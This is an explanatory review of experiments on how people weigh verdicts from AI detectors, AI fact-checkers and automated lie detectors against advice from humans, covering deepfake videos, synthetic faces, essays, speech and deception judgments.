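Fu and Hanaki also asked students whether AI or people would be more accurate at this task. Students whose advice came from the source they thought more accurate gave it about 0.09 more weight. The link was strongest in the 2025 GPT-4 group, where those who thought AI was better gave its advice about 0.22 more weight than the others did. It did not appear for advice from linguists. The question was only about people in general, so a student could think that AI beats most people and still trust a linguist. In the main sessions, students answered the question after the task, so they may have based their opinion on what they had just done.

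Following Vodrahalli and colleagues, advice-taking can be split into whether people change their answer and how far they then move. In the main sessions, students changed 88.5% of their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice and 73.1% after seeing a peer's. Dividing the average weights by these shares gives a weight on advice of roughly 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for peers among the changed answers. If students had moved only as far for GPT-4 as they did for peers, its average weight would have been about 0.40, so about three quarters of its advantage came from how far they moved. They adopted GPT-4's exact number in 18% of the answers they changed, compared with 4% for peers.

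Vodrahalli and colleagues detected no such difference in how far people changed their answers, but their participants saw the same advice under either label. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, the numbers themselves differed between sources, and students may have found GPT-4's easier to adopt.

Fu and Hanaki report that when advice is far from a student's first estimate, the student is more likely to change the answer but more cautious about how far to move. They measure caution as the number of points left between the final answer and the advice. A student who always moved halfway would end up 5 points from advice that was 10 points away and 30 points from advice that was 60 points away, and so would count as more cautious about distant advice despite giving it the same weight. In the simpler of their two models, each extra point of distance between the first estimate and the advice added half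 a point to the remaining gap, which is what a constant weight of 0.5 would produce.

### Paying for a second opinion

In a separate experiment, *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) had 158 students at two universities estimate the AI-written share of 22 news articles. Half the groups could buy access to a chat with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, which the researchers had instructed to make the same estimates. The others could buy a chat with another student. Before each half of the experiment, students bid up to 500 yen. In each round the computer drew a random price, and students who had bid at least that much usually got access at that price. Under this arrangement, people do best by bidding what the help is worth to them.

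The articles came in two versions. In one, GPT-2 had continued the human text, and in the other GPT-4o had.

| Text to judge | Help on sale | First average bid | Bid after 11 articles | Accuracy at first reading | Accuracy at second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-4o | 202 yen | 213 yen | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-2 | Another student | 87 yen | 76 yen | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 207 yen | 244 yen | 67.4% | 67.7% |
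| GPT-4o | Another student | 110 yen | 92 yen | 68.8% | 70.0% |

Students bid about twice as much for the AI as for a peer, but students offered the AI did not become more accurate. The accuracy figures include rounds in which students had no help, so they understate any benefit from an adviser. But in regressions, having access in a given round did not raise final accuracy either. On the GPT-4o articles, both groups scored below the 72.5% they would have got by always answering 50.

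The researchers also tested GPT-4o alone, running it 25 times on each article. It did better than the students' unaided first estimates on GPT-2 text but worse on GPT-4o text. Students had underestimated its performance on GPT-2 text and overestimated it on GPT-4o text. Their bids for it barely depended on which model had written the articles, even though its usefulness did.

Feedback did not correct the bids. After 11 articles, each student saw how much their answers had improved in rounds with and without help. By the end, students in the AI groups were less likely to say that AI would outperform people, and those in the peer groups had a higher opinion of people. Yet students who could buy the AI's help were more likely than the others to raise their bids after the feedback.

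People may bid high for a chatbot's advice for reasons other than excessive trust. Chatting with a stranger under a two-minute limit takes effort and may feel awkward, while pasting an article into a chatbot is easy. Fu and Hanaki acknowledge that liking the brand or the interface may have affected the bids. An editor might also choose a detector over a colleague's opinion because it is more convenient, then give its result more weight than its accuracy justifies.

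### Warnings from AI and from human fact-checkers

Many more people have taken part in experiments on fact-checking labels, which concern whether a claim is true, not who or what produced the text. But people do not judge the two separately. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults saw an article, which was labelled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made people think the article was less accurate, although it concerned only the article's origin. A detector's verdict on origin can therefore affect whether people believe the story.

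In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) had 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter rate their trust in eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no labels. For the others, every false post carried a warning attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. On a scale from −1 (complete distrust) to +1, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.16, the fact-checkers' by 0.13, other users' by 0.12 and the platform's by 0.11. The AI warning's slightly larger effect was no longer statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons.

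Who issued the warning mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI warning had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers and 0.20 for other users. Among people who trusted news organisations, the AI warning worked no better than the others. A likely reason is that people suspicious of the press see fact-checkers as part of it. *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among 506 participants. Those inclined to believe in conspiracies were sometimes more willing to act on corrections to conspiracy stories when the fact-checker was an AI, perhaps because their suspicion is directed at people.

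Other results do not fit this pattern. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both. Horne found no reliable effect of politics, and any differences were in the opposite direction, with conservatives responding more to AI warnings than to the platform's. *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people in which attributing a fact-check to AI made it no more effective, even among those who strongly believed that machines are objective.

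The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Horne points out that an earlier study, which ranked fact-checkers first and AI last, looked only at whether people intended to share false stories. Horne measured both sharing and trust, and found that the source made little difference to sharing, partly because few participants wanted to share anything to begin with.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, suggest another reason for the mixed results. They showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts supposedly checked by either an AI or human fact-checkers. The checker gave contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or offered no explanation. Participants believed that machines are more objective and precise than people but lack human judgment. According to McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally,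 but for different reasons*, a Penn State report on the study, these beliefs cancelled out, so overall trust in AI and human fact-checkers was similar. Participants trusted AI more to spot telltale wording and people more to piece together evidence. With only about 49 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in trust.

If Liao and colleagues are right, people should favour AI advice when a judgment seems to depend on surface features and human advice when it seems to depend on weighing evidence. Deciding whether a machine wrote an article seems to be the first kind of task, and the students in Fu and Hanaki's study gave GPT-4's advice more weight than a peer's. But they also gave linguists' advice a high weight, so they did not see the task as suited only to machines. A direct test would give the same people AI and human advice on whether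 a machine wrote an article and on whether the article is true.

Horne's warnings were always correct, so believing them never misled participants. Real AI fact-checks contain errors. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment with an early version of ChatGPT, which identified 90% of false headlines as false but only 15% of true headlines as true. It was unsure about most of the true ones. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

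The reaction to uncertainty may not have been a mistake. ChatGPT gave an unsure answer for more than half of the true headlines and at most a tenth of the false ones, so an unsure answer raised the odds that a headline was true at least fivefold. Anyone who knew these rates should have believed such headlines more. Participants did not know them, and most readers would not guess that "unsure" usually meant "true".

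### Paintings, documents and handwriting

Specialists have long judged the origin of paintings, manuscripts and signatures, and software now does too. Experiments that test whether people follow the expert's judgment or the algorithm's are hard to find, and there may be none. The painting task in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study comes close, but its human adviser was an anonymous member of the public, and participants judged the painting's period, not whether it was genuine.

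The weight students gave the linguists suggests that people would give an expert's title a lot of weight, even when the expert is no more accurate than they are. Opinion surveys suggest the same. In the British survey in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 54% of respondents said they trusted fact-checking organisations to detect deepfakes, 46% scientific experts and 37% AI. But an art expert usually has evidence, such as records of a painting's past owners, that a linguist reading a short news article lacks. People might follow the art expert because of the title or because of that evidence, so an experiment would have to vary the two separately. It would also need objects whose origin is certain, such as paintings a forger has confessed to making.

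## Experiments that show people a detector's verdict on text, images, video or sound

Researchers who show people an AI detector's verdict choose or make the fakes themselves, so they know which verdicts are right. They can therefore measure how much a verdict changes people's judgments and whether it makes those judgments more accurate. Their experiments rarely include a human adviser, so most can't show whether a person's advice would have had more influence.

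### A detector that was usually right

In 2019 and 2020, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and others ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for software that could spot manipulated videos. The winning program correctly classified about 65% of 4,000 test videos, half of which were fake. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, tested what people do with that program's predictions.

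Two online studies with 15,016 participants tested how well people spot deepfake videos. In the first, 5,524 people saw a fake beside the original video and said which was which, without any help. In the second, 9,492 people judged one video at a time. Most of them were visitors to a public website, but the results on advice come from 304 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Nearly all of the Prolific group judged 20 videos, knowing that half were fake. The videos were ten-second clips of unknown actors, drawn from a set of 50. Participants moved a slider to show how confident they were that a clip was or was not a deepfake, saw a detection program's estimate of the chance that it was one, and could then move the slider again.

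Participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73% after they saw the program's predictions. The program was right about 40 of the 50 clips, or 80%, so the average participant would have done better by copying it. Groh and colleagues also averaged everyone's answers to each clip, and the averages of the answers people gave after seeing the predictions were more accurate than the program. An editor working alone with a detector is in the same position as an individual participant, who on average did worse than the program.

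However, the program happened to do unusually well on these 50 clips. It scored 65% on the full contest set, no better than the participants did unaided, so someone who knew only that figure beforehand would have had no reason to copy its answers.

When the program was right, participants became 10.4 points more accurate after seeing its estimate. On the ten clips where it was wrong or undecided, they became 2.7 points less accurate. The loss looks small because the program was undecided on most of those ten. The shares that Groh and colleagues report imply that it gave seven of them a 50-50 estimate and mistook three fakes for real clips. On one of these three, a blurry fake that the program gave a 28% chance of being a deepfake, accuracy fell by 18 points.

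Groh and colleagues also included deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the program rated as only 2% and 8% likely to be fake. Participants' accuracy fell from 56% to 34% on Kim and from 70% to 55% on Putin after they saw these estimates. Unlike the program, viewers could consider whether either man would give such a speech in English. The researchers suspect that the program failed because its training videos contained swapped faces, while these fakes had altered lip movements.

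If a right verdict adds 10.4 points and a confident error subtracts about 18, people gain only when the detector is right more than roughly 64% of the time. Three clips are too few to set this threshold precisely, and they include the most harmful error among the 50. But the program scored only 65% on the full contest set, and the video detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested averaged less than that even on a standard benchmark. An average gain from a detector that was right 80% of the time is therefore weak evidence that detectors would help people judge newer videos.

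All of the program's outright errors on the 50 clips were fakes it judged genuine, so the experiment shows what happens when a detector misses a fake, but not what people do when it flags a genuine video.

### What people left unused

Participants spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and 3 seconds deciding whether to revise it. They moved the slider in 24% of trials and crossed the midpoint in 12%. If their errors were unrelated to the program's, they would have disagreed with it in about 31% of trials, which would mean they changed sides in somewhat more than a third of disagreements.

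The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues that found people overlooking flickering faces used these data. In a later paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimated how much useful information each set of answers contained. They imagined an ideal forecaster who never watches the clips but sees somebody's answers and knows from past data how often each answer goes with a fake. The forecaster's score for each clip is

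score = 1 − (stated probability of a fake − truth)²

where the truth is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip. When half the clips are fake, a forecaster with no information does best by always saying 50%, which scores 0.75. The most the forecaster could score would come from using everything together: the program's estimates, people's own answers and seven hand-labelled features of the clips.

The program's estimates alone supplied about 65% of the possible gain between those two points, people's unaided answers 15%, and people's answers after seeing the estimates 30%. (The program's accuracy on the contest set was also about 65%, but this is a coincidence.) If participants had copied the program's estimates, their final answers would have supplied more than twice as much of the gain as they did.

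Knowing whether someone in the clip had dark skin would improve a forecast based on the program's estimates more than one based on people's answers, so people had made better use of that feature. The best possible answer would therefore have drawn on both the program's estimates and people's answers.

These percentages are limited because the seven features leave out whatever else a careful viewer might see in the clips. It is also unclear exactly whose answers Guo and colleagues analysed. They give the sample as 5,524 people recruited on Prolific, which is the size of Groh and colleagues' first study, but participants in that study saw no predictions.

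### "Real" verdicts and "synthetic" verdicts

An experiment needs both false alarms and false all-clears to show whether people treat alarms and all-clears differently. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) included both in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*. Each of their 390 participants judged 32 photographs of faces using one supposed detector and 32 using another. The researchers told them that one detector had a false positive rate of 3% and the other 30%. Neither detector existed. The researchers set each one's verdicts to be right on exactly half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones, so the verdicts gave no information about whether a face was real. Participants received no feedback that could have revealed this.

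Before starting, half the participants read about two harmful uses of synthetic media, including a faked kidnapping. The last column of the table is the sum of the two acceptance rates minus 100. This equals how often people called a face real after a "real" verdict minus how often they did so after a "synthetic" one, so people who ignored the verdicts would score 0.

| Group | Stated false positive rate | Accepted "real" verdicts | Accepted "synthetic" verdicts | Effect of the verdict |
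|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing about harms | 3% | 67% | 59% | 26 points |
| Read nothing about harms | 30% | 74% | 53% | 27 points |
| Read about harms | 3% | 70% | 57% | 27 points |
| Read about harms | 30% | 72% | 63% | 35 points |

Worthless verdicts thus strongly influenced people who said they did not trust the detectors. On a 7-point scale, average trust was 3.75 for the supposedly better detector and 3.62 for the other, both below the midpoint. People's trust ratings did not predict how often they accepted a detector's verdicts.

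Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment accepted "real" verdicts more often than "synthetic" ones. In human-factors terms, they showed more reliance (trusting an all-clear) than compliance (heeding a warning). The researchers connect this with the implied truth effect, in which putting warnings on some items makes the items without warnings more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when participants are told the labelling policy. But every face in Zhou and colleagues' experiment carried a verdict, so participants had no missing warnings to interpret.

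A general tendency to call faces real could produce the same pattern. Someone who ignores every verdict and calls 60% of faces real will appear to accept 60% of "real" verdicts and 40% of "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues could not measure this tendency because they did not ask for a first judgement and had no group that judged without verdicts. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, undergraduates who judged faces without help called about 68% of them real. If Zhou and colleagues' participants would have done the same without verdicts, "real" verdicts hardly moved them, while "synthetic" verdicts had more influence, lowering the share they called real by 21 to 31 percentage points. The participants and pictures differed between the studies, so this is only a possibility, but it means that acceptance rates alone cannot show which kind of verdict influences people more.

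The stated error rates had a puzzling effect among participants who had read nothing about harms. They accepted fewer "synthetic" verdicts when they believed the false positive rate was 30% rather than 3%, but the drop was much smaller than it should have been. If a detector caught 90% of synthetic faces and half the faces were synthetic, a face it flagged would be 97% likely to be synthetic at the 3% rate but only 75% likely at the 30% rate. Participants also accepted more "real" verdicts from the detector with the higher rate. Under the same assumptions, those verdicts would be slightly less reliable, since 12.5% of the faces it called real would be synthetic, compared with 9% for the other detector.

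Zhou and colleagues suggest participants assumed that a detector that flags so many real faces would rarely miss a fake. The assumption is reasonable, because a looser threshold raises hits along with false alarms, and the researchers had not given a hit rate. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. In this group, the verdicts had almost the same effect for both detectors, and participants just called more faces real overall when they believed false alarms were common.

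By contrast, participants who had read stories about harms accepted more "synthetic" verdicts from the detector with the higher false positive rate, and about equally many "real" verdicts from both. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a preference for caution when the danger seems great, but their own check does not support that. At the end of the experiment, participants who had read the stories rated the risk of synthetic images slightly lower than the others did (4.78 versus 4.90 out of 7), and the difference was not significant. The stories may have changed people's answers in some other way.

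### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Social media users usually see labels on only some posts, which could create an implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half the pictures were AI-generated, and half the pictures of each kind illustrated a true claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on all the generated pictures and only on those. For a third group, the labeling was wrong on a third of the posts, with some generated pictures unlabeled and some photographs labeled. Participants said whether they believed the claim, not whether the picture was genuine.

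Participants treated the label as evidence about the claim. They rejected false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But labels made them less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. Participants who saw labels on some posts were also more likely than those who saw no labels to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs.

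If a platform labels most generated pictures, an unlabelled one is more likely to be a photograph, just as a picture is more likely to be real if a detector doesn't flag it. People go wrong when they also treat the missing label as evidence that the caption is true. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, on a measure where 0 means no ability to tell them apart.

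Wrong labels influenced people too. Participants in the group with errors still took a label on a generated picture as a sign that the claim was false, and were more easily misled when the label was missing. The results for real photographs were in the same direction but not statistically reliable, perhaps because each person saw only four wrongly labelled ones.

People could not tell which labelling system was making errors. Of the participants who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed generated pictures without a label, compared with 72% of those who had seen some. Similarly, 49% said they had noticed photographs wrongly labelled as AI-generated, compared with 53% of those who had seen some. An impression that a detector makes mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it does. Asked which error was worse, about a third of participants chose the missing label, a sixth chose the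 wrong label, and nearly half thought them equally bad.

The changes were small, and the effect may be specific to pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that Altay and Gilardi, who put AI labels on news headlines, found no effect on unlabelled headlines. The outcome measured also differs from the one in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, because people who disbelieve a claim may still think the picture is a photograph.

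Whether a label has any effect also depends on what people expect to find. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and described some as AI-written. This description lowered trust only when readers believed the set included both AI-written and human-written profiles. A label can set an item apart only if readers think the other items are different. Because every AI label was wrong, the experiment could not show whether people respond differently to correct labels.

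With a general warning, viewers know that fakes are present but not which items are fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos of Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Exactly one was, and 78.4% of participants failed to identify it as the only fake. Of those who chose a single video, 39.3% chose correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Even with the warning, viewers had to rely on their own weak ability to spot fakes. A verdict on each item gives viewers more information, but they may copy its errors.

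### A score beside an essay

Suspicion about an essay's origin can affect how teachers judge several of its qualities, whereas a verdict in the experiments on pictures and video could affect only one answer. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to grade the same Chinese course paper on online education. The teachers also received a report from a fictitious detector, "AcademicCheck", which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For about half the teachers shown each percentage, the report also marked four formulaic sentences in red and advised checking them by hand.

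Teachers who saw a score of 87% thought it more likely that AI had written the paper, which is a sensible response. They also gave the paper lower marks for originality, language and logical structure, and a lower mark overall. Suspecting that AI wrote the paper may explain the lower mark for originality, but every teacher read the same argument, and its logic doesn't depend on who wrote it. The red highlighting affected teachers' views of the language and made them more likely to ask for a revision or an explanation. For several of the marks, the effect of the score depended on whether the report also highlighted sentences.

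Every teacher saw a report, so the experiment cannot show whether the 87% figure lowered marks, the 7% figure raised them, or both. It also did not measure whether teachers relied too much on the detector, which would require several papers of known origin and some wrong verdicts. The teachers reported what they would do about an imaginary student, and only 16 of them had used such a tool before.

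The meaning of a score like 87% is uncertain. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, lists three things an instructor might take "98% AI-generated" to mean: the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. An instructor who mistakes the share of machine-looking text for the probability that AI generated the essay may treat a few conventional sentences as near-proof of cheating.

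The weight a detector's score deserves also varies widely between detectors and between writers. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them. At that false positive rate, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 even if the detector caught every machine-written essay. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged.

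Published accuracy figures would not help a teacher much in interpreting a detector's verdict. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, compared 16 text detectors on the same 5,000 texts. MAGE and Pangram-EditLens both had an AUROC of 91%, but with the false positive rate held at 1%, MAGE caught 4.2% of the machine-written texts and Pangram-EditLens caught 58.3%. At that rate, if 10% of a class's essays were machine-written, an essay flagged by MAGE would have a 32% chance of being machine-written, and one flagged by Pangram-EditLens an 87% chance. A detector's score can also vary widely between tests. Creo and Ranganath cite an AUROC of 99% for Fast-DetectGPT in its original paper, and 84%, 55% and 46% in later tests by others.

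Creo and Ranganath argue that a bare percentage gives a professor no way to defend an accusation, and they built a detector that points to suspicious passages and explains them. They tested the quality of the explanations but not their effect on readers' judgements. *ExaGPT* (2025) displays similar passages as evidence, and its developers asked people to judge from that evidence whether a verdict was correct. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the highlighted sentences were ordinary phrases that proved nothing.

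### Verdicts on sound

A detector might help people most with sound. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people, who listened to English speech, about half of it faked by 138 synthesis systems. Listeners were right 68.7% of the time and the researchers' own detector 94.5%. If the detector is equally accurate on real and fake speech and its errors are independent of the listeners', a clip that it flags as fake but a listener thinks is real is still 89% likely to be fake, so the listener should nearly always accept the detector's verdict.

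Müller and Choong did not test whether listeners would follow the detector, because the game showed its verdict and the correct answer only after the listener had answered. Players therefore had feedback that editors lack, and over 20 clips they would typically have seen the detector make one mistake while they made six. Players' accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, though some of that difference may reflect who kept playing. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on speech from two of the newer kinds of system, and Müller and Choong warn that detectors often do badly on systems absent from their training data.

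Listeners have also become more suspicious. In a similar game in 2021, they recognised 72.7% of real recordings as real, compared with 64.1% in the new study, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. The two games used different fakes, so the comparison is imperfect. But Groh and colleagues' recruited participants also grew more suspicious within a single session, becoming about 0.9 percentage points more likely to call a video fake with each one they watched. When a detector wrongly flags a real recording, a listener may now already doubt it and take the verdict as confirmation.

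For videos with sound, *Fooling the Mind Twice* proposes interfaces that point out artefacts in the face or the voice, but leaves future experiments to test whether these or a detector's verdicts improve people's judgement. It recommends that such experiments measure changes in how readily people call things fake, as well as their accuracy. If researchers counted only the fakes people caught, a detector that merely made listeners more suspicious could seem to help them hear the difference between real and fake.

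## Experiments with automated lie detection

When a detector flags an essay as AI-generated, it implies that the student cheated, whereas flagging an anonymous picture as synthetic accuses nobody in particular. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts how an autistic professor and an autistic student were falsely accused of using AI, the professor over ordinary emails. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) asked 74 students in Vermont why someone in a short conversation might have said "this feels very chatgpt". Some read it as a way of dismissing or scolding the other person, not as a comment on the text.

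In lie-detection experiments, software labels a person's statement truthful or deceptive, and a participant decides whether to accept the label. Accepting a "deceptive" label means accusing someone of lying, so if people hesitate to accuse others, they should resist "deceptive" labels more than "truthful" ones.

### Why people hesitate to accuse

The communication researcher Levine explains much of this hesitation with truth-default theory. According to this theory, people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and they usually do not even consider that someone might be lying. Triggers include an inconsistency, an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a third party, such as a detector's verdict. Levine regards the default as useful because most people are honest most of the time and communication depends on trust.

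Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* explains that it changes which errors people make without making them more accurate. For example, someone who calls 80% of statements true at random will correctly judge 80% of the truths and 20% of the lies, or 50% overall if half the statements are lies.

Experiments mostly measure truth bias, the tendency to judge statements as true, because asking people whether a statement is a lie interrupts their default assumption that others are honest. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* argues that without such a prompt, people's accuracy at spotting lies as they happen approaches zero.

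People who suspect a lie may also not say so because they think a false accusation is worse than being fooled. Researchers cannot distinguish this reluctance from truth bias using only yes-or-no answers.

### Letting people overrule the software

For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some writers described their own plans, and the others pretended that a stranger's plan was theirs. A program trained on 80% of the statements classified 69% of the rest correctly.

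The researchers then had 586 people rate 325 of the remaining statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group worked without the program's help. For the other two groups, the slider started at the program's score. One of these groups could move it anywhere, while the other could move it by at most 10 points. The results below use the average of about three people's ratings for each statement.

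| Judge | Accuracy | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 26% |
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |

The program's entire advantage disappeared when people could overrule it. They agreed with its verdicts 47% of the time, as often as people who had never seen them, so they seem to have ignored its scores. They knew only that an AI program had learned from other statements, not how accurate it was.

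People with the 10-point limit were nearly as accurate as the program. They caught fewer lies than it did and accused fewer honest people, as if they had raised its threshold. If half the statements were lies, about 70% of their accusations would be correct, compared with 66% of the program's. Someone who wants most to avoid false accusations might prefer their answers. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that limited adjustment works well, partly because it stops people from making the results much worse.

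Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias for the poor result when people could freely overrule the program. As evidence, they note that people moved the slider towards "truthful" much further for lies than for truths, a pattern absent among people who started from the neutral midpoint. But people who ignored the program would produce the same pattern, because its scores started the slider further from "truthful" for lies, on average.

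Accuracy would not have improved here if software had decided the clear cases and people the doubtful ones, as is often proposed. On the 101 statements that the program scored between 45 and 55, the program was right 56% of the time, people alone 47%, and people who could overrule the program 49%.

### Who asks for a verdict, and who follows it

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave accusations a cost. Each of 2,040 participants judged one statement about somebody's weekend plans and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus. The researchers' algorithm was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements.

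| Group | Access to the algorithm | Accused the author | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 19% | 46% |
| Forced | Everyone saw its verdict | 30% | 56% |
| Blocked | People could ask, but nobody received a verdict | 23% | 48% |
| Choice | People who asked received a verdict for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |

Without the algorithm, participants accused only 19% of authors of lying. This need not be a mistake, because a person who cannot tell lies from truths earns just as much on average by believing everyone, and doing so spares the authors' bonuses.

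In the forced group, people accepted 87% of "truth" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts. This gap overstates their resistance to accusing, because even without advice, 81% of people called a statement true and only 19% called it a lie. If the statements the algorithm flagged looked no more suspicious to unaided people than the others, a "lie" verdict raised accusations by 21 points, to 40%, while a "truth" verdict cut them by only 6 points, to 13%. In that case, "lie" verdicts changed people's answers more, even though people accepted them less often.

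Participants still followed "lie" verdicts less often than they should have to maximize their earnings. These verdicts were right 63% of the time, so accepting one instead of calling the statement true raised the expected payment by about 13 pence. Participants may have thought this too little to justify costing a possibly honest author a bonus.

About a third of the people who could ask for a verdict did so. In the choice group, those who paid for a verdict accepted 94% of "truth" verdicts and 85% of "lie" verdicts. The forced group accepted "lie" verdicts less than half as often. In the blocked group, people who asked for a verdict but did not receive one accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% among those who did not ask. von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who ask are not inherently more inclined to accuse, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

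The forced group may therefore have been a mix of two kinds of people. If 32% of them followed "lie" verdicts 85% of the time, and the rest ignored the algorithm and accused 19% of authors as in the baseline, the group would accept 40% of "lie" verdicts, which is the observed rate. Paying for a verdict may also make people more committed to using it, and the researchers acknowledge that a free algorithm might attract more users who follow it less.

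People consulted the algorithm more often if they believed that it did better than they or the average person would, or that it made few false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation did not predict whether they consulted it, which is evidence against the idea that people do so mainly to shift the blame.

Going by these results, a teacher who asks a detector to check an essay is more likely to accept an accusation than an editor whose software screens every picture automatically, however accurate the detector is.

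### Do people reject confident accusations?

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 2025) tested whether people respond to a lie detector's accuracy and confidence. Each of the 373 participants judged ten accounts of surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them deceptive, and also read why the author might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer.

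Beside each account, participants saw a verdict from a fictitious AI model on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), and then gave their own judgment on the same scale. One group learned that the model was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts were right at those rates. The model's confidence had five levels, from "indecisive" (less than 10 points from zero) to "very confident" (at least 40 points from zero). The researchers expected people to stay closer to the accurate model's verdicts when it was more confident.

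Loconte and colleagues found that the more confident the model was, the further people's answers were from its score. On average, answers were 19.4 points from the model's score when its verdict was "deceptive" and 5.3 points away when it was "truthful". Differences in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, which matters mostly for the "truthful" verdicts. When the researchers ignored direction, the gap between the two kinds of verdict was about 8 points instead of 14.

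However, distance from the advice is a poor measure of rejection, a problem it shares with Fu and Hanaki's measure of caution. Someone who ignores the model and always answers +15 will be 20 points away when the model gives a score of −5 and 60 points away when it gives −45.

Adding the average deviation to the midpoint of each confidence band gives a rough estimate of people's final answers after a "deceptive" verdict.

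| Model's confidence | Model's score | Final answer, 89% model | Final answer, 54% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5 | +3 | +1 |
| Poorly confident | −15 | −3 | +1 |
| Moderately confident | −25 | −10 | −3 |
| Confident | −35 | −9 | −7 |
| Very confident | −45 | −19 | −6 |

With the accurate model, people's answers moved further towards "deceptive" as its accusations became more confident, although not all the way. With the weak model, their answers barely moved, which is a reasonable response to advice that is right 54% of the time.

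The same estimates suggest how much weight people gave the accurate model. Between the lowest and highest confidence levels, the model's "deceptive" scores moved by 40 points and people's answers moved by about 21, a weight of 0.54. The weight was 0.42 for "truthful" verdicts. These rough figures give no sign that people discounted "deceptive" verdicts more than "truthful" ones.

Participants' answers may have ended farther from "deceptive" verdicts than from "truthful" ones because people tend to believe others, a tendency called truth bias. Suppose someone would answer +15 without advice and always moves halfway to the model's score. They would end 20 points from an average "deceptive" score of −25 and 5 points from an average "truthful" score of +25, almost exactly the distances that Loconte and colleagues found. Truth bias could explain the result without any aversion to confident accusations.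 The experiment cannot confirm this, because participants did not answer before seeing the model's score and no group judged without the model.

The evidence that accuracy, confidence and the kind of verdict interact is also fragile. The interaction was significant among the 373 participants analyzed, but the researchers had excluded another 120, mostly for failing attention checks. When they included everyone, the interaction no longer met their 1% threshold for significance. The exclusions were reasonable, since 52 of the 120 could not recall the model's accuracy and so could hardly respond to it. But the effect was small even among the 373.

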